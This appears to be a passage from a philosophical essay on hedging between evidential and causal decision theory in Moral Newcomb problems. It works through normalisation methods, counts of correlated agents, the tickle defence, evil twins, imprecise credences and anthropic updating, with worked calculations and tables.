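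Hedden considers a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion times x, while average happiness would fall by only x/2. An agent who hedges between total and average utilitarianism would have to adopt the policy unless she were more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Philosophers call this *swamping*, and many take it as a sign that the scale is wrong. According to the objection, letting EDT and CDT agree when there are no correlated agents is the same mistake as letting the two utilitarian views agree about a one-person world.

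MacAskill and colleagues reply that the shared scale doesn't always favour EDT. In their example, Evil Twin, Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity. A 99% reliable predictor puts either $20,000 for the charity or nothing in Box B, following the same rule as in Moral Newcomb. The agent's evil twin faces the same problem with all amounts halved, and his choice is perfectly correlated with hers. He gives his money to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels a dollar given to the charity.

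Without the twin, the evidential expected values are:

EEV(box B only) = 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800

EEV(both boxes) = 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $10,200

Without the twin, EDT favours one box by $9,600. If the agent takes one box, the twin almost certainly does too, and his one-boxing does $4,800 more expected harm than his two-boxing would. This reduces the evidential stakes to $4,800. CDT favours two boxes by $10,000 with or without the twin. An agent who maximises meta expected value therefore needs more than 67.6% credence in EDT to take one box, up from 51% without the twin.

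The example proves that causal stakes can be higher than evidential stakes on the shared scale. It would prove this without the twin, since $9,600 is already less than $10,000, and in Almost Equal Amounts the evidential stakes were zero. The twin adds a case where a correlation *reduces* the evidential stakes.

MacAskill and colleagues also claim that the utilitarian comparison has no such exceptions, because once the total and average views agree about one-person worlds, the stakes are never higher for the average view. That is true only if the population is fixed. Suppose Hedden's policy doubled the population to 12 billion instead of quadrupling it. Total happiness would stay the same, so the total view would be indifferent, while average happiness would still fall by half. Both scales therefore allow exceptions, so exceptions can't be what makes one scale fair and the other biased.

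The complaint was about typical decisions, so one unusual case doesn't answer it. MacAskill and colleagues say that cases like Evil Twin are "few and far between". They argue that with many correlated agents, it would be a striking coincidence if the correlations left EDT with lower stakes. (A large population of evil twins would raise the evidential stakes again, though in favour of two-boxing.) If they are right, EDT does swamp CDT in practice, as the objector said.

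A better answer is that swamping isn't always a fault. Makins calls it the other side of sensitivity to stakes, so anyone who hedges has to accept some of it. The one-person scale is suspect because neither version of utilitarianism gives a reason why the two should agree in one-person worlds in particular. By contrast, there is a reason to use the shared value function that doesn't depend on correlated agents, and EDT dominates only if the agent believes there are many correlated agents.

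### Rescaling each theory by its spread

A rival approach, *variance normalisation*, would prevent the swamping whatever the agent believes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread around its average. The method rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, and the agent then maximises expected value using the rescaled numbers.

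The aim is to give two theories equal influence when an agent has equal credence in them, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call "equal say". One case they want to avoid involves an agent who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% of her credence to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views value a life equally, she must almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

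They give two main arguments for using variance. The first is that a theory that values all options equally has no influence on a choice, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. Under the ordinary notion of distance, this is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. When the agent's credence in a theory rises by a tiny amount, her choices are expected to improve, as that theory measures it. Equalising variance makes this expected improvement the same for every theory.

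The method has a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version rescales the theories separately for each decision. When there are only two options, this makes the stakes equal for every theory, so an agent choosing between EDT and CDT would in effect be following My Favourite Theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that the narrow version can also lead to cycles, in which an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. They prefer the broad version, which sets one scale for all the decisions an agent might face, so some decisions can matter more than others.

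But under the broad version, the wager largely fails. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face Moral Newcomb or an ordinary rescue in which, on both theories, she can save ten lives or none. For choices between two options, equalising the average variance amounts to dividing each theory's stakes by their root mean square, the square root of the average of their squares. The table shows the effect when correlated agents multiply the evidential stakes by 1,000.

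| | Stakes in Moral Newcomb | Stakes in the rescue | Root mean square | Rescaled stakes in Moral Newcomb | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1 | 10 | 7.11 | 0.14 | |
| EDT, no correlated agents | 8.8 | 10 | 9.42 | 0.93 | 13.1% |
| EDT, both decisions multiplied by 1,000 | 8,800 | 10,000 | 9,419 | 0.93 | 13.1% |
| EDT, only Moral Newcomb multiplied by 1,000 | 8,800 | 10 | 6,223 | 1.41 | 9.0% |

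If the correlated agents multiply the stakes by the same factor in both decisions, the spread of EDT's values grows by that factor too, so dividing by the spread cancels the increase. With this method, the agent needs 13.1% credence in EDT before she should take one box, however many people decide as she does. On the shared scale, the correlated agents lower the threshold from 10.2% to about 0.01%.

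The cancellation is incomplete if some decisions have far more correlated agents than others. But multiplying the stakes only in Moral Newcomb lowers the threshold to just 9%, and a larger multiplier would hardly lower it further. If a decision makes up half of those an agent might face, its rescaled stakes cannot exceed 1.41. The limit rises to 1,000 for one decision in a million, so the wager could keep much of its strength in choices that are both rare and unusually well correlated.

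Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the scale using the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities she starts with before seeing any evidence, so that the scale stays fixed as she learns. If astronomers later convinced her that there were a thousand times as many correlated agents as she had expected, the evidential stakes would presumably rise on that scale. The factor of a thousand cancels fully only if her starting expectations already included it.

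### Choosing a scale when the values are shared

MacAskill is an author of both proposals, but they were made for different situations. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold that the right method depends on whether the theories are comparable. The chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* recommends normalising by variance when they aren't. Since EDT and CDT seem comparable, this favours the shared value function.

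Variance normalisation could still have a role. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that an agent might rescale theories even when she knows how they truly compare, to stop those with enormous stakes from having too much sway. Someone who finds the wager's conclusion fanatical could adopt the method as a deliberate limit on such theories, but she could no longer describe the rescaled numbers as the amounts really at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories actually compare.

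In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that methods that avoid comparing value across theories, such as variance normalisation, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent takes seriously. This may be tolerable when value can't be compared across the theories, but it is harder to accept when it can.

A more direct objection applies when both theories share the same values. In the example above, once correlated agents have multiplied all the evidential stakes by 1,000, the method gives a single life about 1,300 times as much weight under CDT as under EDT. Yet the altruist values a life the same as she did before. It counts for less in the evidential calculation only because more people elsewhere decide as she does, which is no reason for her to value it less. For her, the shared value function measures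 the stakes better, and anyone who rescales it needs a separate argument that high stakes should count for less than their full size.

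## Counting correlated agents and computing the threshold

When both theories use the same value function, the evidential stakes depend on how many agents' choices are correlated with the altruist's, and how strongly. In the simplest case, the world is finite and N other agents each face their own Moral Newcomb problem, with separate predictors who are right 99% of the time. All of these agents share the altruist's values, and her choice is equally strong evidence about each of them. The *correlation strength*, δ, is the probability that another agent takes one box if she does, minus the probability that the agent takes one box if she takes both. For the two copies on different planets, δ was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

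### The rule for a finite world

By EDT's reckoning, an agent who takes one box saves 8.8 more lives than an agent who takes both. If the altruist takes one box, the probability that any given other agent does the same is higher by δ, which adds 8.8 × δ lives per agent. Together with the 8.8 lives in her own problem, this gives:

EDT's stakes = 8.8 × (1 + Nδ)

CDT's stakes stay at one life. An agent who maximises meta expected value should therefore follow EDT when:

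p × 8.8 × (1 + Nδ) > (1 − p) × 1

Solving for N gives the number of other agents she needs:

N > [(1 − p) / (8.8 × p) − 1] / δ

MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent with 1% credence in EDT. Weighted by her credences, one-boxing has 0.088 lives in its favour and two-boxing has 0.99, so the evidential stakes must grow 11.25-fold for the two options to tie. This requires Nδ to be 10.25. If her choice shifts each of the other agents by only one percentage point, the options tie at 1,025 others, and one more favours one-boxing. Eleven perfect copies would also be enough, because only the product of N and δ matters.

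If an altruist set her credence in EDT at 21%, the share of decision theorists who favour one-boxing, she would be well above the 10.2% at which one-boxing wins without any copies, so she would not need the wager to choose one box. Moral Newcomb is an easy case for EDT because box A contains so little.

A harder version puts nine doses in box A and changes nothing else. The evidential expected value of taking only box B is still 9.9 lives, but that of taking both boxes is now 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 19, or 9.1. EDT's stakes fall to 0.8 lives, while CDT's rise to 9. With no correlated agents, she would need to be nearly 92% confident in EDT to take only box B. At 10% credence in EDT, the evidential stakes must be 101.25 times as large, which takes about 10,025 agents at δ = 0.01. The table gives the number of other agents needed at this δ for three levels of credence.

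| | Credence needed with no others | Others needed at p = 10% | Others needed at p = 1% | Others needed at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dose in box A | 10.2% | 3 | 1,025 | 11,253 |
| Nine doses in box A | 91.8% | 10,025 | 111,275 | 1,123,775 |

At 1% credence, making the case harder for EDT multiplies the required number of correlated agents by about a hundred, and so does lowering her credence from 10% to 0.1% in the nine-dose version. A large enough population could still contain that many agents in either case. However, positively correlated agents with the same values can only magnify a preference that EDT already has. In the nine-dose version, EDT favours one box only if the predictor is right more than 95% of the time. If the predictor is right 94% of the time, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and a million correlated agents would strengthen that recommendation.

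Real agents would differ in how closely they resemble the altruist and in how much is at stake for them, so the term 8.8 × Nδ becomes a sum of each agent's stakes multiplied by that agent's δ. If the altruist is unsure how many such agents there are, she should use the sum's expected value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million agents adds as much as ten thousand for certain.

### How many people might face such a choice

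MacAskill and colleagues base the size of the population on Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future, from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length. Settling the accessible universe would allow at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, the figure is at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience.

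These numbers estimate how many people could exist, and Bostrom uses them to show how much extinction would destroy. For the wager, an agent needs the number of people she *expects* to exist, which could be far lower. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, gives one way to calculate it. A 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, is enough to make the expected future population 10¹⁴. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call 10¹⁶ a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number.

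Demographic projections can give much smaller figures. Geruso and Spears (2023) project that if the whole world reached and kept today's US fertility rate, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

The next table gives, for each estimate, the share of future people who would have to face a problem like the altruist's and be correlated with her at δ = 0.01.

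| Future lives | Source | Share needed, one dose in box A, p = 1% | Share needed, nine doses in box A, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Geruso and Spears | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 3 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Global Priorities Institute | 1 in 98 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion |

Even the lowest estimate leaves plenty of people, so the weak point of the argument is probably the share of them who count as correlated agents, rather than the size of the future. MacAskill and colleagues say that some future people, and some similarly reasoning aliens, will probably approach "Newcomblike problems" as the altruist does. But those agents must also face such problems, with enough at stake, and the paper gives no estimate of how often that happens. MacAskill and colleagues call the number of correlated agents and the strength of the correlation "a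 thorny empirical matter" on which reasonable people will disagree. They claim only that their figures are conservative and that believing them would not be unreasonable.

Someone who disputes only the figures still has to accept the odd conclusion that beliefs about people in the distant future bear on which box to take today, as MacAskill and colleagues point out.

Future people on Earth also differ from strangers on another planet because the altruist might influence them. If some of them hear of her choice and imitate it, and their predictors have not yet made their forecasts, her example would affect what those predictors put in the boxes. Encouraging people to become one-boxers would then have a benefit under CDT too. The stakes under CDT are therefore exactly one life only if she cannot affect the other agents. If she can, the causal case for taking both boxes may be weaker than the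 formula implies.

### Where the correlation strength comes from

MacAskill and colleagues assume a δ of 1% for illustration. A simple statistical model shows what an agent would have to believe to arrive at that figure.

Imagine a large group of people who reason in similar ways and face the same problem. Some unknown fraction of them, θ, will take one box, and the altruist regards herself as a random member of the group. She describes her uncertainty about θ with a Beta(a, b) distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown fractions. Her best estimate of θ is then a / (a + b), and the sum a + b measures how firmly she holds it. Each choice she observes adds one to a (for one-boxing) or to b (for two-boxing). Her own choice is an observation like any other, so:

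P(another one-boxes | she one-boxes) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

P(another one-boxes | she two-boxes) = a / (a + b + 1)

δ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

If she starts with no idea what people do and treats every value of θ as equally likely, a and b are both 1. Switching her own choice then moves her estimate for anyone else from one third to two thirds, so δ is one third. At 1% credence in EDT, she needs only 31 others. If a + b is 100 instead, δ is just under 0.01 and she needs about 1,035. So the paper's 1% figure for δ corresponds roughly to the beliefs of someone who has already seen a hundred people choose.

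Psychologists have long discussed this kind of inference as the false consensus effect, the tendency of people who hold a view to think it more common than people who don't hold it do. Krueger (1994) argues that the tendency need not be a mistake. He compares a woman who enjoys Bergman's films to someone who has drawn one blue chip from an urn of unknown contents, and who should therefore estimate a higher proportion of blue chips than someone who has drawn nothing. Dawes (1999) likewise holds that people can infer how common something is from a single observation, including one of their own behaviour. A causalist can accept all this, since it concerns what a choice reveals once someone has made it, and deny only that this evidence is a reason to make the choice.

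In the model, evidence about other people's choices also quickly reduces how much the altruist can learn from her own. In the survey of Less Wrong readers, 804 people chose between the boxes. If she started from a uniform prior and treated those readers as members of her group, δ would fall to 1/807, or about 0.12%, and she would need roughly 8,300 others at 1% credence. As a rule of thumb for that credence, the agents whose choices she has not seen must outnumber those whose choices she has seen by about ten to one. A few surveys will therefore matter little if billions of people are still to come.

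Putting everyone in one group is the model's main simplification. A committed causalist would take both boxes whatever the altruist did, so his δ is close to zero. The strongest correlations are probably with people who, like the altruist, are torn between the theories and have thought about hedging. There are fewer such people, but she has seen fewer of them choose, so δ may be larger for them. The model also rules out negative correlation, because members of the group share a single unknown fraction.

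### Whether knowing one's inclinations removes the evidence

If the altruist knew θ exactly, she would learn nothing more about it from her own choice, and δ would be zero. One objection to the wager is that she can come close to this knowledge by introspection. Before choosing, she notices that she is drawn to one box. From this she learns what similar people are drawn to, and her choice then gives her no further evidence. Statisticians would say that her inclination *screens off* her choice from θ.

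Ellery Eells developed an argument of this form, the "tickle defence", to show that evidentialists can agree with causalists about smoking and about Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets it out in steps. The example is the Smoking Lesion with a gene, C, in place of the lesion. Eells holds that the gene can influence whether a person smokes, the act A, only through her beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of these. Once T is given, the gene makes no further difference to the act:

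P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

If she knows T for certain, she can drop it from both sides. Independence runs in both directions, so the act makes no difference to the probability of the gene:

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

Smoking is then no longer bad news, so EDT permits smoking. In the wager, C would be whatever the altruist has in common with distant agents. Her beliefs and desires would reveal C, so her choice would not be evidence about those agents.

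Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, relies on the same correlations for his own argument and considers this objection, which he traces to Arif Ahmed's discussion of medical cases. He replies that similar agents have similar desires and impulses and also *respond* to them in similar ways. An agent learns about other people's impulses by noticing her own, but she learns how people respond to them only by seeing what she ends up doing.

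The reply works because Eells, according to Khan, assumed that the common cause does not act by changing the agent's decision rule. He thought her training and the other causes of her rationality would overwhelm any such influence. That is believable for a gene that makes people enjoy cigarettes. But the agents in the wager are alike largely in how they reach decisions, which is the possibility Eells set aside.

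The Beta model helps estimate the remaining correlation. Among people who, like the altruist, know that they lean towards one box but have yet to decide, an unknown fraction will follow that inclination. Her own choice is one observation from which to estimate that fraction. If her opinion about it is as firm as if she had seen a thousand such people choose, δ is about 0.1%, and at 1% credence in EDT she needs some 10,260 others with the same leaning. Self-knowledge therefore raises the number of agents she needs, perhaps by a lot. To defeat the wager outright with a billion such people, it must bring δ below about one in a hundred million, and few people can predict their own response to a hard dilemma that well.

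A more thorough version of the objection builds self-knowledge into deliberation. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an evidentialist should use the probabilities she expects to have once she has decided. Simon Huttegger, borrowing a model from Brian Skyrms, has her revise her beliefs continuously as she leans one way or the other, until her act no longer gives her evidence about what is in the boxes. Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem this process leads to two-boxing however one fills in the details. In Death in Damascus, a woman must stay in Damascus or pay a small price to flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to whichever city he predicted she would choose. Khan finds that in this case the process leads evidentialists and causalists to the same choice only with further, questionable assumptions.

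The result about Newcomb's problem matters more for the wager. If Huttegger's account is the right form of evidentialism, EDT and CDT agree about Moral Newcomb, so there is nothing to hedge. An altruist who gives his account some credence should leave that credence out of p, which covers only the versions of EDT that favour taking one box. If she has 2% credence in evidentialism and divides it equally between Huttegger's version and the ordinary one, p is 1%. The threshold rule then applies as before.

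### Which values the count requires

The rule treats a life saved by a distant agent as worth exactly as much as one the altruist saves herself. To relax this, let w be the weight she gives to the distant life. She should follow EDT when:

p × 8.8 × (1 + wNδ) > (1 − p) × 1

For an egoist playing for money with the same ratio of payoffs, w is zero and the threshold stays at 10.2%. With 15% credence in EDT she would take one box, but with 5% she would take both, no matter how many copies she had. A partial altruist who values a distant life at a hundredth of one she saves herself needs a hundred times as many agents as the full altruist, or 102,500 in the paper's example. That is still a tiny fraction of 30 billion, so partiality weakens the wager much less than one might expect, provided that w does not shrink with distance.

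Wilkinson holds that any plausible moral theory counts distant effects as much as nearby ones. His claim is about which outcomes are *better*, and he notes that little follows from this alone about what a person ought to do, since people may, for instance, have special duties to their families. He thinks the step from "better" to "ought" is safest when someone is helping others without breaking any moral constraint or neglecting anyone close to her. Moral Newcomb seems to be such a case, though many decisions are not.

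The rule also adds up the lives saved by different agents, which assumes that each agent contributes separately to the value of the world. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes the same assumption and observes that it holds for total utilitarians but not for those who care about average wellbeing across the universe. In his model, when there are many agents, each can ignore her own contribution because what the others produce matters so much more.

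An average utilitarian can probably still use the rule. In a very large population, saving one more life changes the average by a tiny amount, and saving two changes it by almost exactly twice as much. Dividing by the size of the population therefore shrinks EDT's stakes and CDT's stakes by the same factor, so the threshold hardly changes. Wilkinson similarly argues that average and egalitarian views give verdicts close to those of additive theories when the world already contains a great deal of value.

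An altruist might also be risk-averse, and prefer saving one life for certain to a gamble with a higher expected number of lives saved. The threshold rule ignores such preferences. Wilkinson mainly argues that they make little practical difference to an evidentialist who believes in enough correlated agents. Under EDT she is in effect choosing for all of them at once, and over many independent gambles the average result approaches the expected value. The argument doesn't cover every case when the number of agents is finite. For any given number, some people will be too risk-averse to choose by expected value, and a few kinds of risk aversion still matter however large the number is.

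Discounting by distance is a bigger threat because it can limit the total. MacAskill and colleagues accept that a steep enough discount would defeat the wager, though they don't regard such theories as leading contenders. Suppose the altruist discounts future lives by 1% a year, and the same number of correlated agents face her problem every year. Then all the agents who will ever face it count for at most as much as a hundred years' worth of undiscounted agents. At 1% credence in EDT and δ = 0.01, the wager succeeds only if at least eleven such agents face the problem each year, even if humanity lasts a billion years.

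## Choosing a prior over helpful and harmful correlations

So far we have assumed that correlated agents share the altruist's values and are more likely to take one box if she does. Either assumption can fail. *Evil twins*, from the earlier case, decide as she does but have opposite aims, so each dose they get leads to a death. An *anti-correlated agent* is less likely to take one box if she does. The table shows how these traits combine.

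| | Shares her values | Holds the opposite values |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to one-box if she does | Good twin: raises EDT's stakes | Evil twin: lowers them |
| Less likely to one-box if she does | Lowers them | Raises them |

In the last cell, an opponent who tends to do the reverse of what she does is useful to her, because if she takes one box, he probably takes both and ends up with one harmful dose instead of ten. Agents whose values are unrelated to hers make no difference.

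Let g be the share of good twins she expects among the N correlated agents, and e the share of evil twins. An anti-correlated agent who shares her values affects the sum as an evil twin does, so e can cover both. The rule for a finite world becomes:

EDT's stakes = 8.8 × (1 + Nδ(g − e))

With a million correlated agents and δ = 0.01, Nδ is 10,000, and tiny changes in the balance have large effects.

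| Good twins | Evil twins | Local stakes multiplied by | EDT's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 49.9% | 21 | 184.8 lives, for one box |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 8.8 lives, for one box |
| 49.9% | 50.1% | −19 | 167.2 lives, for two boxes |

At 1% credence in EDT, the altruist should take one box only if the multiplier exceeds 11.25, which means she expects more than about 50.05% of the twins to be good. With ten billion correlated agents, 50.000005% would be enough.

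In the last row, both theories recommend taking two boxes. MacAskill and colleagues don't count this as a counterexample to the wager, because the stakes are still higher under EDT, so it still determines the decision. That is fair for Moral Newcomb, but a majority of evil twins would also affect choices on which the two theories normally agree. Wilkinson points out that saving a life may be evidence that agents with opposed preferences are letting people die. Suppose the altruist can save ten people from drowning, and acting on her values makes each twin one percentage point more likely to act on his. With a multiplier of −19, EDT favours letting them drown by 190 lives, while CDT favours the rescue by ten. An agent who maximises meta expected value and has more than 5% credence in EDT should therefore let them drown. So a defender of the wager needs some confidence that helpful correlations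 outweigh harmful ones, not just that the two are unequal.

### Whether an even balance would be a coincidence

MacAskill and colleagues argue that induction favours positive correlation. Unless the altruist has some reason to think she is special, she should expect more agents who tend to choose as she does than agents who tend to choose the opposite. Wilkinson adds that the altruist knows one agent who reasons as she does, herself, and many others who reason in fairly similar ways. Her acquaintances often choose differently from her, but her choosing an option is not evidence that they will avoid it. She would be in a surprisingly special position if strangers elsewhere differed from her acquaintances in this respect.

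This seems right, but it applies only to anti-correlation. An evil twin's choices are positively correlated with hers, so evidence that agents reason alike doesn't make him less likely.

MacAskill and colleagues address evil twins with the same argument from coincidence that they used to defend the shared scale. The arithmetic partly supports them. In the example above, the correlations reduce the stakes for EDT only if the share of good twins is between 49.99% and 50%. At any other share, the stakes are at least as large as they would be without the correlations, in one direction or the other.

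But EDT uses the agent's probabilities, and she doesn't know the actual balance. Suppose she is certain that the balance is uneven, but thinks it equally likely that 60% of the twins are good and 40% evil, or the reverse. The multiplier is 2,001 in the first case and −1,999 in the second, for an average of 1. Taking one box is equally likely to be good or bad news about the rest of the universe, so her stakes are 8.8 lives, just as if she were alone.

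A defender could say instead that it would be a coincidence for her *credences* to balance so exactly. If she thought a good majority 51% likely instead of 50%, the multiplier would be 41, which is more than enough at 1% credence in EDT. This is a better argument, but she still needs a reason to lean towards good twins, because doubting that the probability is exactly 50% is not a reason to raise it rather than lower it.

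### Reasons to expect more good twins

She is certain that one agent, herself, has both her way of reasoning and her values. How much evidence this gives her about the other agents depends on her prior. If she regards herself as a random member of the group, as in the earlier model of δ, and has a uniform prior over the share of good twins, her own case raises her estimate of that share to two thirds and the multiplier to about 3,334. If she instead thinks that a separate toss of a fair coin settled each agent's values, her own values are no evidence about anyone else's, and the multiplier stays at 1. Both priors are even-handed between good and evil twins, so even-handedness alone doesn't determine the multiplier.

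An evil twin can use the same argument to conclude that his own values are the common ones. This objection isn't decisive, because if everyone in a population split 60–40 assumes they are in the majority, six in ten will be right. But the argument requires an agent to treat herself as a random draw from the population, which is controversial for an evidentialist.

Evolution provides a different kind of evidence. Creatures whose reasoning regularly defeats their own ends tend to die out, so the survivors should decide in somewhat similar ways. Their values may also partly converge, though distant species have no reason to agree about matters such as the best colour for a room. Animals that feel pain and raise young probably prefer happiness to suffering in most cases, and it's harder to see what would select for the opposite preference. Good twins can matter even if they are uncommon. If 2%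 of correlated agents were good twins, 0.5% were evil twins and the rest had unrelated aims, the multiplier would be 151.

The argument from evolution is weaker for artificial minds, which could in principle combine great intelligence with almost any goal. If people build many such minds for extortion or out of malice, evil twins could outnumber good ones. There is no obvious reason to expect this, though, since most builders would presumably want minds that serve goals they approve of.

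The best reason for optimism is probably that values and reasoning go together. Someone who worries about distant strangers, takes EDT seriously and wonders whether to hedge probably got there by reasoning much as the altruist did, and is likely to care about similar things. The formula leaves this out because it gives every agent the same δ. Suppose that a thousand agents resemble her closely, with δ = 0.5, and all share her values, while the other 999,000 have δ = 0.01 and are split evenly between helpful and harmful. The 999,000 cancel out, but the thousand similar agents add 500, for a multiplier of 501. This argument requires very little knowledge of the universe as a whole, only that agents who reason like her are more likely to share her values.

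### When the twins investigate

An altruist with evenly balanced credences could try to find out which kind of twin is more common before choosing a box. EDT might seem to recommend this, since under EDT thousands of lives depend on the answer, but her twins are in the same position and will do the same research.

Suppose that 60% of the twins are good, that the evil ones are exact copies of the altruist except for their reversed values, and that the research never goes wrong. She learns that her side is the majority, and each evil twin learns that his is the minority. The good and evil twins now have different evidence, so perhaps an evil twin's choice tells him nothing about what the good twins will choose. If it still did, he would have a reason to take both boxes, because most of the agents he could expect to do the same are working against him. But if only other evil twins decide as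 he does, he takes one box, because he wants them to get their ten doses. The altruist reasons the same way about the good twins and also takes one box. On this argument, she no longer counts the evil twins once the research is done, and e falls to zero.

Even so, EDT gives her no reason to do the research. She can predict that every twin will take one box whatever they discover. That is good news if her side is the majority and equally bad news if it isn't, so at even odds the two cancel.

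It's also doubtful that the correlation breaks. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, considers a woman who must make the same decision in a white room or a black one. He argues that what she does in the white room is evidence about what she would do in the black room, unless she has reason to think that the colour affects her choices. Learning that one is in the minority is more relevant to the decision than the colour of the walls, but in the story above, good and evil twins still reason the same way from opposite findings to the same box. Once they know this, their choices are evidence about each other again, the evil twin has a reason to take both boxes after all, and the argument starts over. Such an unstable correlation is a poor basis for ignoring evil twins.

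### Indifference and imprecise credences

If the altruist finds no reason to favour either kind of twin, she might apply the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Then g equals e, the distant agents no longer affect the calculation, and she again needs more than 10.2% credence in EDT to take one box.

The principle works well when we know that the possibilities mirror each other. If an urn holds a coin biased towards tails for every coin equally biased towards heads, the probability that a randomly drawn coin lands heads is one half. The altruist has no such knowledge about twins. She has different kinds of considerations, about evolution, deliberate design and malice, and may not know how to weigh them against each other. Being unable to weigh them is different from judging that they balance. If she thought they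 were equal, one more modest argument for good twins would settle the matter, but if she can't weigh them, it would probably leave her as unsure as before.

*Imprecise credences* represent this second condition. Instead of a single probability function, she has a set of them, one for each weighing she finds reasonable. On a common rule, she must prefer one option only if it does better on all of them. Suppose her estimates of the share of good twins range from 49% to 60%, and the rest are evil. In the example with a million agents, the multiplier then ranges from −199 to 2,001. At 1% credence in EDT, the meta expected value of one-boxing ranges from 18.5 lives worse than two-boxing to 175.1 lives better, so the rule requires neither choice.

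This helps the causalist less than it might seem. According to CDT, two-boxing is better by exactly one life, which is too little to settle the choice against so wide a range unless her credence in EDT is below about 0.006%. So a theory she hardly believes can leave her without guidance even when the theory she does believe gives a definite verdict. She could adopt a further rule of ignoring any theory that gives no definite verdict, and then follow CDT, but she would have to defend that rule separately. If she found the link between values and reasoning convincing enough to put every estimate between, say, 55% and 90%, the wager would succeed despite the imprecision.

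### Uncertainty about the size of the population

The threshold rule needs an expected number of correlated agents, and for some priors that number isn't finite. Suppose the altruist gives probability 1/2 to there being two correlated agents, 1/4 to four, 1/8 to eight, and so on. Each possibility adds one agent to the expected number, so the total is infinite. If δ is above zero and the surplus of good twins is fixed, the stakes under EDT are then infinite, and any nonzero credence in EDT meets the threshold.

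Nearly all of this comes from populations that nobody has a particular reason to believe in. If she cuts the prior off at 10¹⁶ agents, the expected number is only 53, and if she cuts it off at 10⁵⁴, it is 179. Both are far below the 1,025 she needs at 1% credence and δ = 0.01, even if all the twins are good. A prior with a thicker tail would give far larger numbers with the same cut-offs, so her conclusion would depend on the part of the prior she has least evidence for.

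Evil twins make the problem worse. If very large populations of both good and evil twins are possible, the expected good and the expected harm are both infinite, and the difference between them has no definite value. This holds even if good twins are slightly more probable at every population size, because the total depends on the order in which the terms are added. To get an answer, she must either limit N or find a way to handle infinite quantities. Wilkinson thinks his own argument from correlation works despite uncertainty about N, since any non-zero chance of infinitely many correlated agents is enough for it, but relying on that chance moves the difficulty to the infinite case.

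### Whether EDT counts the copies twice

Her own existence may be evidence about N too. The rules for drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists and has certain observations are called *anthropic*. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, compares three of them:

- The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) raises the probability of a world in proportion to the number of observers in it who have one's evidence.
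- The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), in its broadest form, raises it in proportion to the share of all observers who have that evidence.
- A minimal form of SSA only rules out worlds in which nobody has it.

SIA can greatly increase the expected number of copies. Suppose the altruist starts with 99% credence that there are a thousand agents with exactly her evidence and 1% credence that there are a million. The expected number is then 10,990. Under SIA, the larger population becomes about 91% likely, and the expected number rises to about 910,000. EDT then multiplies her stakes by the number of copies, so a larger population counts twice, by making that world more probable and by making her choice there more important.

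Critics regard this as double counting, and DiGiovanni discusses an example from Paul Christiano. The altruist thinks a mathematical claim is 50% likely to be true, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Betting at odds of 99 to 1 seems right. But suppose she has many copies, each with a calculator, and cares about everyone's winnings. If the claim is true, 99 times as many of them see this report as if it is false. Under EDT, she multiplies by 99 a second time and is willing to bet at 9,801 to 1. This can happen even if she knows the size of the population, as long as she is uncertain how many agents share her evidence.

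The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday a woman goes to sleep and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. On waking, SIA puts the probability of heads at one third, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. A critic can use this to build a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her on average. The value of the waking bet depends on her theories:

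| | Probability of heads | Winnings counted on tails | Expected value of the waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with SIA | 1/3 | $12 | +$1.67 |
| EDT without the update | 1/2 | $12 | −$3.50 |
| CDT with SIA | 1/3 | $6 | −$2.33 |

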